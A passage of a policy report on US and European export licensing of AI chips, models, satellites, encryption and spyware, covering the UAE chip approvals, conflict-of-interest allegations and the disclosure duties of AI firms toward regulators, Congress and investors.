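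The UAE's good partnership over Iran is a reasonable argument for rewarding an ally, but it has little to do with chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that this did not mean the UAE had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". BIS addressed that concern separately, citing the UAE's own export-control system and the American officer stationed there. It is hard to judge from outside how well either works.

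Supporters also want the Gulf to build on American technology. If Washington refuses to sell the chips, they argue, the monarchies will turn to Huawei, and China will gain the revenue and influence. That threat is weaker for training frontier models, which needs more powerful hardware than running existing ones. EnterpriseAM notes that no rival matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals. The Gulf states therefore have few good alternatives for now, and Washington could probably have demanded more in return.

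Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute expects American cloud companies and the Gulf states to become locked in to each other. The companies get cheap energy and land, and the Gulf states get data centres that still depend on US suppliers. But once the companies have spent billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi, they will lobby against any decision to cut off supplies.

### The case against

Critics most often object that chips or computing power could pass from the Gulf to China, a risk the published conditions target. Other critics doubt that so much computing power should be outside the United States at all, and the war has given them a new reason. Attacks in March 2026 hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

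Those conditions do little to limit what the recipient government does at home. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court gave life sentences to 43 people after a mass trial of dissidents and activists. A security service can search intercepted messages or identify faces in a crowd with the same chips a hospital uses. The July exemption covers government agencies and doesn't exclude the police or the intelligence services. Since 2020 BIS policy has been to consider human rights when reviewing most licence applications, but an exempt agency's suppliers don't have to apply for a licence.

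BIS made crime-control items, as well as chips, eligible for the STA exception, although other restrictions may still exclude some of them. The United States controls police equipment partly to keep it from governments that would use it to commit abuses.

The war in Sudan raises a related objection. UN experts found credible evidence that the UAE had supplied the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. The UAE denies arming the group. In January 2025, the US government determined that the group had committed genocide. According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, suppliers no longer need a licence merely because they know an item will go into certain missile, rocket or drone projects in the UAE. American companies can also service and finance such projects more freely. In explaining the rule, BIS praised the UAE's conduct towards Iran and did not mention Sudan or human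 rights.

Exporting the chips could also concentrate power. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees national security and controls the UAE's main AI company, so the company's chips have no owner independent of the security services. Rulers have traditionally needed many officials, informers and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI does more of that work, a small ruling group may need less cooperation from everyone else. This danger is harder to demonstrate than diversion, but an American licence for a company the ruling family controls could add to it even if no chips are diverted.

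### The World Liberty Financial investment

Sheikh Tahnoon also became a business partner of President Trump's family while his companies were seeking chips. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company backed by Tahnoon, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, one of his largest sources of income in 2025.

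A few months after the agreement, MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using a digital currency issued by World Liberty. The chip framework was announced within weeks. According to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026), Senate Democrats alleged in June 2026 that the UAE had received at least ten favourable decisions after investing.

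The White House denies any conflict of interest. A World Liberty spokesman called the alleged link to chip policy "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor his envoy Steve Witkoff, who co-founded the business, was involved in the transaction. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.

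These denials leave much of the charge unanswered. A president can have a conflict of interest in a deal he didn't negotiate, and Trump reported income from this one. Kessler spoke only about his own conversations. According to the New York Times, Witkoff pushed for the UAE to get chips while his family and Trump's were receiving the cryptocurrency money.

It is much harder to show that the investment caused the approvals. The UAE had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allocation of 35,000 chips in November 2025 without any reported stake in World Liberty, and the UAE pulled ahead of Saudi Arabia only after fighting Iran. The comparison is imperfect, since the Saudi sovereign fund had invested $2 billion with Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The public evidence supports the charge of a conflict of interest but does not prove an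 exchange of favours.

Licensing law offers little protection against such a conflict. The president can dismiss at will all the officials who decide on new recipients in the UAE, and the main criminal statute on conflicts of interest does not apply to him. Courts can rarely review decisions under ECRA. The Constitution bars federal officials from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, and in October 2026 a shareholder of the cryptocurrency company Circle sued over the investment on that ground. Circle says it had no part in the suit. Similar cases from Trump's first term ended without a final ruling on the merits.

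### Congress since the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. Representative Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, responded "Lawyer up", the conservative outlet The Post Millennial reported in *Dem lawmakers gleefully plan to target Trump family crypto firm*. World Liberty and the Tahnoon stake are among the Democrats' main targets.

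The Tehran Times article *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies* relays a Washington Post report that Democrats had told Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar to expect investigations. The Tehran Times is Iranian and has an obvious interest in the subject. Congress cannot subpoena foreign governments, but it can question American bankers, lawyers, company executives and officials. It can also delay arms sales to punish a government that refuses to help.

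The formal steps reported since the election have mostly concerned China. On 12 November Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal told the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia's licences to sell chips there. They can't compel testimony until January, according to International Business Times UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, still under Republican control, planned December hearings with Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On the UAE, Representative James Walkinshaw renewed his criticism on 25 November, but only in a social media post.

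Even a hostile majority in Congress would find the July rule hard to undo. The president must notify Congress before a major arms sale, and Congress can vote to block the sale. Chip licences for the Gulf involve no comparable step. Members could pass a new law, but Trump could veto it, so for the next two years investigation is more realistic than repeal.

### Foreign policy and type of regime

The Gulf decisions support the view that licensing ties firms to the foreign policy of the government that issues the licences. OpenAI could agree to join Stargate UAE, but it could not equip the site with advanced chips until Washington approved. Under the same statute, one administration refused exports and the next approved them, though the Gulf monarchies remained authoritarian throughout. Alliance and the risk of diversion explain both these decisions and the country groups, and neither factor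 depends on how a government treats its own people.

Licensing kept large numbers of chips out of the Gulf for years, and G42 cut ties with Huawei while it was trying to win access. Both effects served the aim of keeping technology from China. A licensing agency could also try to limit domestic surveillance by refusing chips to a security ministry or requiring audits of how it uses them. ECRA allows such conditions because it lets the government restrict exports for foreign policy reasons, but it does not require them.

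Firms that build in the Gulf also face the risk that this policy will change. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened to downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion. BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5 without first inviting public comment, and it could remove the country the same way. OpenAI and its partners might then need a licence for every new shipment of chips to their data centre in Abu Dhabi.

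## What licensing did in satellites, encryption and spyware

The Gulf decisions are too recent to show what the buyers will do with their chips, but licensing has a longer record in satellites, encryption and spyware. Companies in all three industries needed licences to sell abroad and had foreign governments among their customers or partners.

### Satellites

US satellite makers began launching on Chinese rockets in the 1980s because American rockets were in short supply, CBS News reported. Each launch needed an export licence and, after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, a presidential waiver of sanctions. In 1996 President Clinton moved most satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Advice about the rockets stayed under the State Department's stricter arms rules, the ITAR, because rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles.

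Chinese Long March rockets carrying American satellites failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996. Hughes had built the first two satellites and Loral the third. Insurers wanted to know the cause before covering more launches, so the companies had a commercial reason to help investigate. After the 1996 crash, Loral led a review committee of Western engineers, including some from Hughes. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance platform. The committee doubted this and urged them to test another part, and the state launch company later revised its findings. The committee's report went to China without a State Department licence. Loral said an employee had sent it by mistake.

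The Cox Committee, the U.S. House select committee that investigated the affair, concluded in its 1999 report that Hughes and Loral had shown China how to make its rockets more reliable and had known they needed a licence. It also concluded that their advice might help China's missile programme. The public version of the report made 38 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*.

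The finding about missiles is the hardest to check, because Chinese engineers would have worked on the fault anyway and the public record does not show how much time the advice saved them. China's rockets did become more reliable, and the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, records 28 successful launches in a row after the 1996 failure.

The companies replied that they had never hidden their help. The Los Angeles Times article *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* reported that the Commerce licences for the three satellites did not require a Defense Department monitor to be present. The White House wanted the trade to continue. In February 1998 the president approved a waiver for a later Loral launch, although the Justice Department feared it could affect a criminal investigation, according to press reports cited by the Senate Intelligence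 Committee.

In 1998, before the Cox Committee reported, Congress passed a law that returned satellite licensing to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999. The law treated commercial satellites as munitions whoever the buyer was, so a British operator faced much the same system as a Chinese one.

The penalties came slowly, starting in June 2000, when Lockheed Martin settled for $13 million over a technical assessment of a Chinese rocket motor that it had given in 1994 to a satellite operator with part Chinese state ownership. The Arms Control Association noted that this was the largest civil penalty yet under the arms-export laws. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in January 2002, including $6 million for better compliance procedures. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million, as SpaceNews reported. The Los Angeles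 Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology* breaks this down into $20 million in cash over seven years, $8 million for compliance, and a $4 million credit for money Boeing had already spent on compliance. According to a Hughes spokesman, the Justice Department investigated Hughes, Boeing and Loral but brought no criminal charges.

How much the 1998 law hurt American manufacturers is still disputed. SpaceWar put the US share of world satellite sales at nearly 70% in 1999. Industry estimates for the following decade mostly fall between 40% and 50%, depending on the years and on whether they count orders or revenue. European manufacturers began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2005, which supports the industry's complaint that the law drove customers away. But demand for communications satellites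 also slumped after the technology boom ended in 2000, and European governments were supporting their own manufacturers. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, US companies estimated that export controls had cost them between $1 billion and $2 billion in sales over four years. Those companies had an interest in looser rules, so the figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

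Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing in 2014. The ban on exporting them to China stayed in place. Correcting the earlier rule, which had also covered close allies, took about fifteen years.

Like satellites, AI chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, but the satellite cases are most instructive about engineering help. The licensed hardware went where it was supposed to go, and the sensitive transfer happened afterwards, when something broke and the customer wanted to know why. An AI firm's engineers could face similar requests after installing a model for a ministry. A Defense Department monitor can sit in on a meeting at a launch site, but AI engineers would be harder to supervise because they can advise a ministry on a video call or by editing shared code.

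### Encryption and the Bernstein case

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government wanted to read foreign communications, so until the end of 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition. It generally let companies export mass-market software only with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to break the 40-bit encryption on a Netscape message in eight days.

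Netscape complied with the export rule by making one browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Foreign developers did not need Washington's permission to sell stronger products. In 1999 a George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

American software also spread abroad. The programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an email-encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

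Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He challenged the rule in court in 1995, arguing that source code is speech because programmers write and read it to exchange ideas. A rule that makes an author get official permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment almost always forbids.

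The district court agreed with him. After the Commerce Department took over encryption licensing, the court reached the same conclusion about the EAR. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that judges could not effectively review their decisions. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a binding appeals decision. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the export rules.

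A developer could use these cases to challenge an order against publishing model weights. The analogy is imperfect because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but hardly anyone could learn much by reading a model's billions of weights. A court might still protect publication because other researchers need the weights to study the model. The argument is much weaker for a private delivery to one ministry, which communicates nothing to the public.

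In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any key length to most countries. They could export mass-market products even to foreign governments after a one-time technical review. Litigation was one of several pressures for the change. American software companies said they were losing sales, more than half of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

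The old export controls on encryption were still leaving websites vulnerable in 2015. Researchers found that year that about a third of secure websites accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s. An attacker could trick a browser into using one of these keys and then break the key.

### How License Exception ENC works

Encryption stayed on the control list after the liberalisation. Exporters rely mainly on License Exception ENC, a section of the EAR that lets them ship without an individual licence if they meet conditions, which are stricter for more sensitive products.

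| Type of product | Before export | After export |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | The company classifies the product itself | Annual list of products |
| Chips, toolkits and some specialised products | Classification request to BIS and a 30-day wait | Sales reports for some products |
| Network infrastructure, unpublished source code and products customised for governments | Classification request and a 30-day wait; some government customers still require a licence | Sales reports twice a year |
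| Published source code using standard methods | Nothing | Nothing |

A classification request describes how the product works, which lets the government examine it before large numbers of foreign customers have it. An ordinary licence covers a particular sale, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies a product once, and the company can then sell it to thousands of eligible customers without applying again. According to BIS, another exporter can also rely on the producer's classification, although it must still file any sales reports due.

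Companies file two kinds of report, neither of which is public. BIS's *Annual self-classification* explains that for the annual report, companies send a spreadsheet of their products to the agency and to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, a contact point at the National Security Agency. The twice-yearly reports cover sales, so officials can use them to see who received a sensitive product.

BIS's *License Exception ENC* puts any product designed or customised for "government end-users" in the most closely monitored group, alongside unpublished source code. A company can therefore sell a standard product fairly freely but must go to BIS if it adapts that product for a foreign ministry.

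BIS has eased its export conditions over time. In 2010 it dropped the 30-day wait and the twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive products, which companies could then export as soon as they had registered online. It later dropped the registration too, and in 2021 it stopped requiring an email notice for most published source code.

ENC is a working mix of licensing and disclosure that has lasted more than 25 years. It suits products that many firms sell in large numbers, because officials could not review every sale. It is harder to tell whether the reports have protected national security, because the government does not publish what it learns from them. The 2010 change suggests that BIS did not think every sales report was worth collecting.

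The method would need changes to work for AI. Further training can give a model new abilities, whereas an encryption product does roughly the same thing after each update, so a model's classification made in January may be out of date by June. Frontier developers are also few enough that BIS could review their largest government contracts one by one, which it could never have done for encryption.

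### Pegasus and Israeli diplomacy

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, infects a phone, copies its messages and can turn on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for use against crime and terrorism. Under a 2007 Israeli law, the company needs the defence ministry's permission both to market the product to a foreign government and to export it. Israeli officials therefore had to approve each sale to an authoritarian government.

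The best evidence that these licences served diplomacy comes from a New York Times investigation published in January 2022. It reported that Mexico and Panama moved closer to Israel in United Nations votes after they gained access to Pegasus, and that sales helped Israel win over Arab governments before the 2020 Abraham Accords. Israel also refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus because it feared angering Russia.

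The most detailed episode concerns Saudi Arabia. According to the newspaper, Israel's defence ministry declined to renew the Saudi licence in 2020 because of abuses. Without the licence, NSO could not maintain the Saudis' Pegasus system, which began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, whose office told the ministry to solve the problem, and the Saudis got Pegasus back. Saudi Arabia had recently opened its airspace to Israeli flights. Netanyahu's spokesman denied that Netanyahu had offered such systems in exchange for political favours.

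The UN votes are weak evidence on their own, because governments change their votes for many reasons. The Saudi episode is stronger evidence because Israel reversed a specific refusal after the Saudi leader made a request to Israel's prime minister. It also shows that the licence gave Israel real control, which Israel used to support its relationship with a government that had murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi two years earlier.

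In November 2021, after a consortium of journalists reported on thousands of possible Pegasus targets, the United States put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on the BIS Entity List. It did so because governments had used their tools against officials, journalists and activists. American suppliers now needed licences to sell to NSO, under a presumption of denial, though NSO could still sell Pegasus. Lenders and possible buyers became wary of the company, and the American defence contractor L3Harris ended talks about buying its technology after the White House objected.

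That same month, Israeli newspapers reported that the defence ministry had cut its list of approved countries for cyber exports from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among those removed. The Israeli government had treated spyware sales as useful to its foreign policy, but it changed course when they began to damage its most important alliance.

NSO survived, and a group of American investors took control of it in October 2025 while it was still on the Entity List. That month a US judge permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp users and reduced a jury's damages award from about $168 million to about $4 million. An affiliate called Circles has licences to export from Bulgaria until 2028, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). A company that loses access to suppliers or markets in one country can still have an affiliate with permission to export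 from another.

### Italy and Hacking Team

Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold spyware that let police and intelligence agencies control computers and phones. In 2012, researchers found that the UAE had used the spyware against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year prison sentence. In 2014, Human Rights Watch documented that the Ethiopian government had used it against opposition members and journalists abroad.

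Emails that a hacker stole from Hacking Team in 2015 show that Italy's economic development ministry invoked a rule on human rights in autumn 2014 and told the company it needed a licence for its exports. Hacking Team complained that this could put it out of business and sought help from contacts in the government and security services. The ministry relented within weeks and later gave the company a global licence covering dozens of countries.

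The ministry withdrew that licence in spring 2016, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside Europe. The decision came after the Italian student Giulio Regeni was murdered in Egypt, when relations with the Egyptian government, one of the company's customers, were at their worst. Officials had known about the company's sales for years, which suggests that the political crisis mattered more than any new information about its software.

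Hacking Team's business also survived, and a new owner turned it into Memento Labs in 2019. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked a Memento product called Dante to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the software was his company's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version.

### The EU dual-use regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) makes human rights an explicit part of export licensing for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Licensing authorities should consider in particular whether buyers will use surveillance products for internal repression. National authorities still decide on the licences.

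Exporters need a licence for any item on the EU's common list, which includes phone-interception equipment and intrusion software. In November 2026 the EU added more data-centre chips. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* explains that the controls already covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000, a threshold well below the H100's score.

Article 5 adds an end-use control for unlisted surveillance items. A licence requirement can arise in two ways:

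1. The national authority tells the exporter that the item may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.
2. The exporter learns of such an intention through its own checks and has to inform the authority, which then decides whether a licence is needed.

The second way depends heavily on the exporter. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reported in October 2024 that the control had seen little use, probably because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Under EU guidelines published that month, a company is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. US export law also counts awareness that misuse is highly probable. A European company that asks few questions may therefore never have to notify anyone, although German officials warn exporters that deliberate ignorance can count as awareness.

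The definition of a surveillance item is also narrow. Developers must have specially designed the item for covert surveillance, which the guidelines interpret as meaning that this is its main purpose. SIPRI found it unclear whether the definition covers facial-recognition software that analyses pictures from visible street cameras. A general-purpose AI model would almost certainly not qualify, even if a secret police force bought it to read intercepted messages, though a specialised tool built on the same model might.

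The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the latest figures on EU surveillance exports. In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export surveillance items. They approved 293 and refused 13, so about 4% of decisions were refusals. In 2023 they issued 330 licences and refused 20 applications, a refusal rate of nearly 6%. Of the 2024 applications, 233 were for interception systems and 18 were for intrusion software.

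A low refusal rate may understate how many sales licensing prevents, because firms may not apply when they expect a refusal, and officials may discourage them informally. But some approvals were for troubling destinations. Human Rights Watch found through freedom-of-information requests that Bulgaria had licensed interception or intrusion technology for Azerbaijan, where the authorities have a record of spying on journalists. The group's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) described similar decisions from 2018 to 2023.

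The regulation also requires the Commission to publish an annual report on surveillance licences, covering applications by item, member state and destination, and the decisions on them. This disclosure duty falls on governments, not on the exporting companies. In practice the Commission lists products and destinations separately, and gives only EU-wide totals for decisions. The 2024 data list 71 destinations but don't show which of them received intrusion software or which applications the authorities refused.

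The Commission argues that so few companies export these products that publishing more detail could identify them. The regulation also says that publishing licensing data could help suppliers outside the EU win business that a member state had refused. That is a reasonable argument for caution about refusals, but not for leaving out the destinations of approved exports, as the Commission also does. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the national data it obtained contained no company names or technical details.

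It could connect Poland with Rwanda only because Poland happened to have reported applications for just one kind of surveillance product and no refusals, so exports of that product to every destination on its list must have been approved. Poland's economic development ministry said it had checked the Rwandan sale for human-rights risks and found none. Only seven member states gave the organisation their data. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, all among the largest exporters, refused or ignored its requests.

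The Commission is evaluating the regulation, including its control on unlisted surveillance items. The public consultation closed on 15 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen utvärderar reglerna om produkter med dubbla användningsområden*.

### Copying, suppliers and the state's interest

The three industries differ in ways that help to explain how well licensing worked.

| | Can the recipient copy it? | How many suppliers? | Did the licensing state want the sale? |
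|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Not the hardware, but advice can spread | A few in the United States and Europe | The White House did; Congress objected from 1998 |
| Encryption | Yes | Hundreds of products worldwide | Security agencies resisted; industry and many in Congress were in favour |
| Spyware | The program can leak, but it needs regular updates | Companies in Israel and most EU countries | Israel often did; EU governments approved most applications |
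| AI chips | No | One dominant designer and very few factories | Depends on the buyer and the administration |
| AI model weights | Yes | Few at the frontier, more for downloadable models | Washington has no settled position |

Copying mattered most for encryption. Once PGP was on computers abroad, a licence requirement could delay an American company's sale but could not take the program away from anyone. The same is true of published AI weights. Licensing matters more for unpublished weights, because training a comparable model costs far more than writing an encryption program did in the 1990s, but it has little effect after the first delivery.

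Spyware is also software, yet Israel could still put pressure on Saudi Arabia after the sale, because phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware exploits and a customer needs a steady supply of new exploits. Model weights do not stop working in this way, so a government that holds them can keep using them for years, though they will gradually fall behind newer models. An API account is closer to Pegasus, because the supplier can end the service.

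The number of suppliers affects whether one country can control a market alone. The United States could not control encryption alone, and its satellite rules gave European manufacturers a chance to compete, even though there were few of them. Washington has more leverage over AI chips, because the Gulf states have few good alternatives. It has less over models that are good enough for surveillance, because a ministry can download a Chinese one.

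How licensing affected authoritarian buyers depended mostly on the licensing state's own interests. Israel could legally refuse any sale of its spyware, which customers could not easily replace, but it still approved sales to governments that spied on dissidents. Italy had the legal power to restrict Hacking Team in 2014 but backed down when the company complained. Both governments tightened their policies when the sales became a diplomatic problem, years after evidence of abuse had become public. An American administration that wants an AI deal with an authoritarian ally would be just as free to approve it.

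## What AI firms must disclose about foreign governments, and to whom

When a government approves a sale for foreign policy reasons, legislators, investors and the public can object only if they know about it. Several US statutes determine what they learn, and Congress wrote most of them before frontier AI firms existed. None requires a firm to list its foreign-government customers.

### Regulators

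BIS learns the most, because licence applicants must tell it who is buying, how much and for what purpose, and suppliers also report some shipments that need no licence. But BIS must keep nearly all of this secret. ECRA's confidentiality clause (50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)) covers applications, licences, advisory opinions, companies' reports and evidence from investigations, so Freedom of Information Act requests for these records will normally be refused.

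An earlier export statute had a similar clause. In 2003, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that had sued for licensing records.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. An application can include prices, designs and customers' names that would be useful to competitors, and companies might be less frank if they expected BIS to publish their answers. These reasons are weaker once a sale is several years old, and weaker for the name of a government buyer than for a chip design, but the clause makes neither distinction.

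Companies can still discuss their own licences and refusals, which is why Anthropic could tell its customers about the June order.

BIS may learn nothing about a transfer of model weights. The Census Bureau collects details of most physical exports worth more than $2,500, but its rules exclude electronic transmissions. If a firm sends EAR99 weights to a foreign ministry over a network, the US government receives neither a licence application nor a shipping record.

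A firm that applies for a licence to sell munitions worth $500,000 or more to foreign armed forces must tell the State Department about commissions totalling at least $100,000 and payments to foreign politicians or parties totalling at least $5,000. The Export Administration Regulations have no equivalent, so a firm that applies to ship chips to a foreign ministry need not say what it paid the people who arranged the deal.

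The Treasury Department collects information about American investment in foreign AI. Its outbound investment rules took effect on 2 January 2025 and covered companies in China, Hong Kong and Macau, along with some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. They ban investment in a company that develops AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Below that level, an investor must notify Treasury within 30 days of closing the deal if the model took more than 10^23 operations, or if the developer intends it for certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots. The notification duty therefore applies to models far below the frontier, since a single H100 chip at full speed could perform 10^23 operations in less than two years.

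Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 and extended it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It gave Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations.

Even the wider version covers investments, not sales. An American firm may have to notify Treasury if it helps set up a joint venture with a Chinese AI developer, but not if it sells a Chinese ministry access to its model. The Gulf states are not on the list, so Treasury would not normally hear about a data-centre venture in Abu Dhabi through this programme. Treasury also keeps the notices confidential.

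Some foreign investments in US companies require a filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. A fund must file in advance if a foreign state owns at least 49% of it and it is buying at least 25% of the votes in a company that handles critical technology or sensitive personal data. Some smaller purchases also require a filing, mainly when the investor gets a board seat or access to technology that would need an export licence. A state fund that buys 2% of an AI firm without such rights usually does not have to file.

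### Legislators

ECRA's confidentiality clause doesn't apply to Congress. The chair of a relevant committee, or its most senior minority member, can ask BIS for any licensing record, but they need to know what to ask for. Under an August 2025 law, they also get a yearly report on applications to supply organisations that are in D:5 countries and on BIS's Entity List or military end-user list. The report doesn't cover sales to the Gulf.

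For arms sales, by contrast, the executive branch must notify Congress first if the value reaches a threshold set by the Arms Export Control Act. The thresholds apply both when the government sells the weapons and when it licenses a company to do so. These were the figures in early 2025, shortly before President Trump told officials to seek higher ones from Congress.

| Buyer | Major defence equipment | Other defence goods and services | Waiting period |
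|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea | $25 million | $100 million | 15 days |
| Other countries | $14 million | $50 million | 30 days |

During the waiting period Congress can pass a joint resolution against the sale, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. The president can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency, as Trump had done with those sales. Committee leaders have more influence before the formal notice, when the State Department consults them privately and usually waits until their objections are resolved.

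This procedure applies to an AI firm only if it is selling an item on the US Munitions List or a related defence service. That might include customised targeting software for an armed drone, but it would not include a $500 million contract to supply an interior ministry with a general-purpose model.

Some members of Congress want similar notice for AI chips. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as introduced, the Commerce Department would have to send two committees a copy of a licence application at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would see the quantity, the final user and every condition. Officials would also have to certify that the buyer does not support its country's military, intelligence or surveillance work, and hand over the analysis behind that certification. Congress could then block the licence by joint resolution, using the fast-track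 procedure for arms sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, described this as the oversight process used for arms sales since 1976.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks opposed the bill, replying "Correct" to a social media post that said it would handicap Trump in dealing with China.

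Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. Its notice clause would make Commerce wait 30 days after notifying Congress, or 60 days for submissions made between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away. The bill leaves out the House version's joint resolution. Congress could still pass a law against a particular sale, but without a fast track, the leadership can decline to schedule the vote.

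The sponsors then turned to the annual defence bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had added the measure to the Senate's bill. Kasanmascheff pointed out in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the version the House passed had nothing comparable. Negotiators still kept the measure in the negotiated bill, at a stage when, as Eastland noted, the White House usually lobbies for final changes. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that the negotiated text gives Congress 30 days to block licences for advanced chips that the bill does not ban outright. This detail is provisional because the negotiators had not released the text by 4 December.

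Congress would learn little about the Gulf under the bill. The House version covers the same countries as the outbound investment law, and the Senate version lets the Secretary of State add others only from group D:5. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar are not on either list.

The House version could reduce what officials learn. It would let American companies that Commerce designates as "trusted" send chips to most countries without a licence, as long as they keep ownership and control of the chips. These companies would have to undergo an annual audit or attest to their compliance, but BIS would no longer receive an application when one of them equipped a new data centre in Riyadh.

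### Investors

Securities law produces the most detailed public information about companies, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) posts their filings online. It applies mainly to companies that have sold shares to the public. Its general test is materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. A small contract with a secret police force might not meet that test, even if it seriously affected the people under surveillance.

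An investor that acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake to the SEC, and the company must name such holders in its prospectus. Non-voting shares do not count toward the 5%. Investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must also file quarterly lists of their holdings, as some Gulf state funds already do. Those lists can include stakes much smaller than 5%, but they cover only listed companies and appear some weeks after the quarter ends.

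A company must file any material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. Selling access to models is ordinary business for an AI firm, so a contract with a ministry stays private unless the firm substantially depends on it. Even then, the company can usually black out commercial details that are not material. Accounting rules also require a company to report when a single customer brings in at least 10% of its revenue. A foreign government counts as one customer under these rules, and the company must disclose the amount of revenue but does not have to name the customer.

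Companies must also disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a close relative of either or a shareholder with more than 5% has a material interest. A state fund with 6% of an AI firm would come under this rule, and the firm might have to report a large contract with another arm of the same state. If the fund held 4% and had no director on the board, neither the stake nor the contract would appear in the firm's disclosures.

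Iran is an exception to all these thresholds. Section 13(r) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 2012, makes a listed company report any business, however small, that it or an affiliate has knowingly done with the Iranian government without US authorisation. The company must describe the activity, give the revenue and profit from it, and state whether it will continue. The SEC passes the report to the president and Congress, and the president must open an investigation into possible sanctions.

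The same section covers anyone under US sanctions for terrorism or weapons proliferation. Russia's security service, the FSB, has been under such sanctions since 2021, so a publicly traded AI firm would have to report even a trivial deal with it. If the firm sold the same product to the Saudi or Emirati security services, it would have to report the sale only if an investor would care about it.

### Anthropic's prospectus

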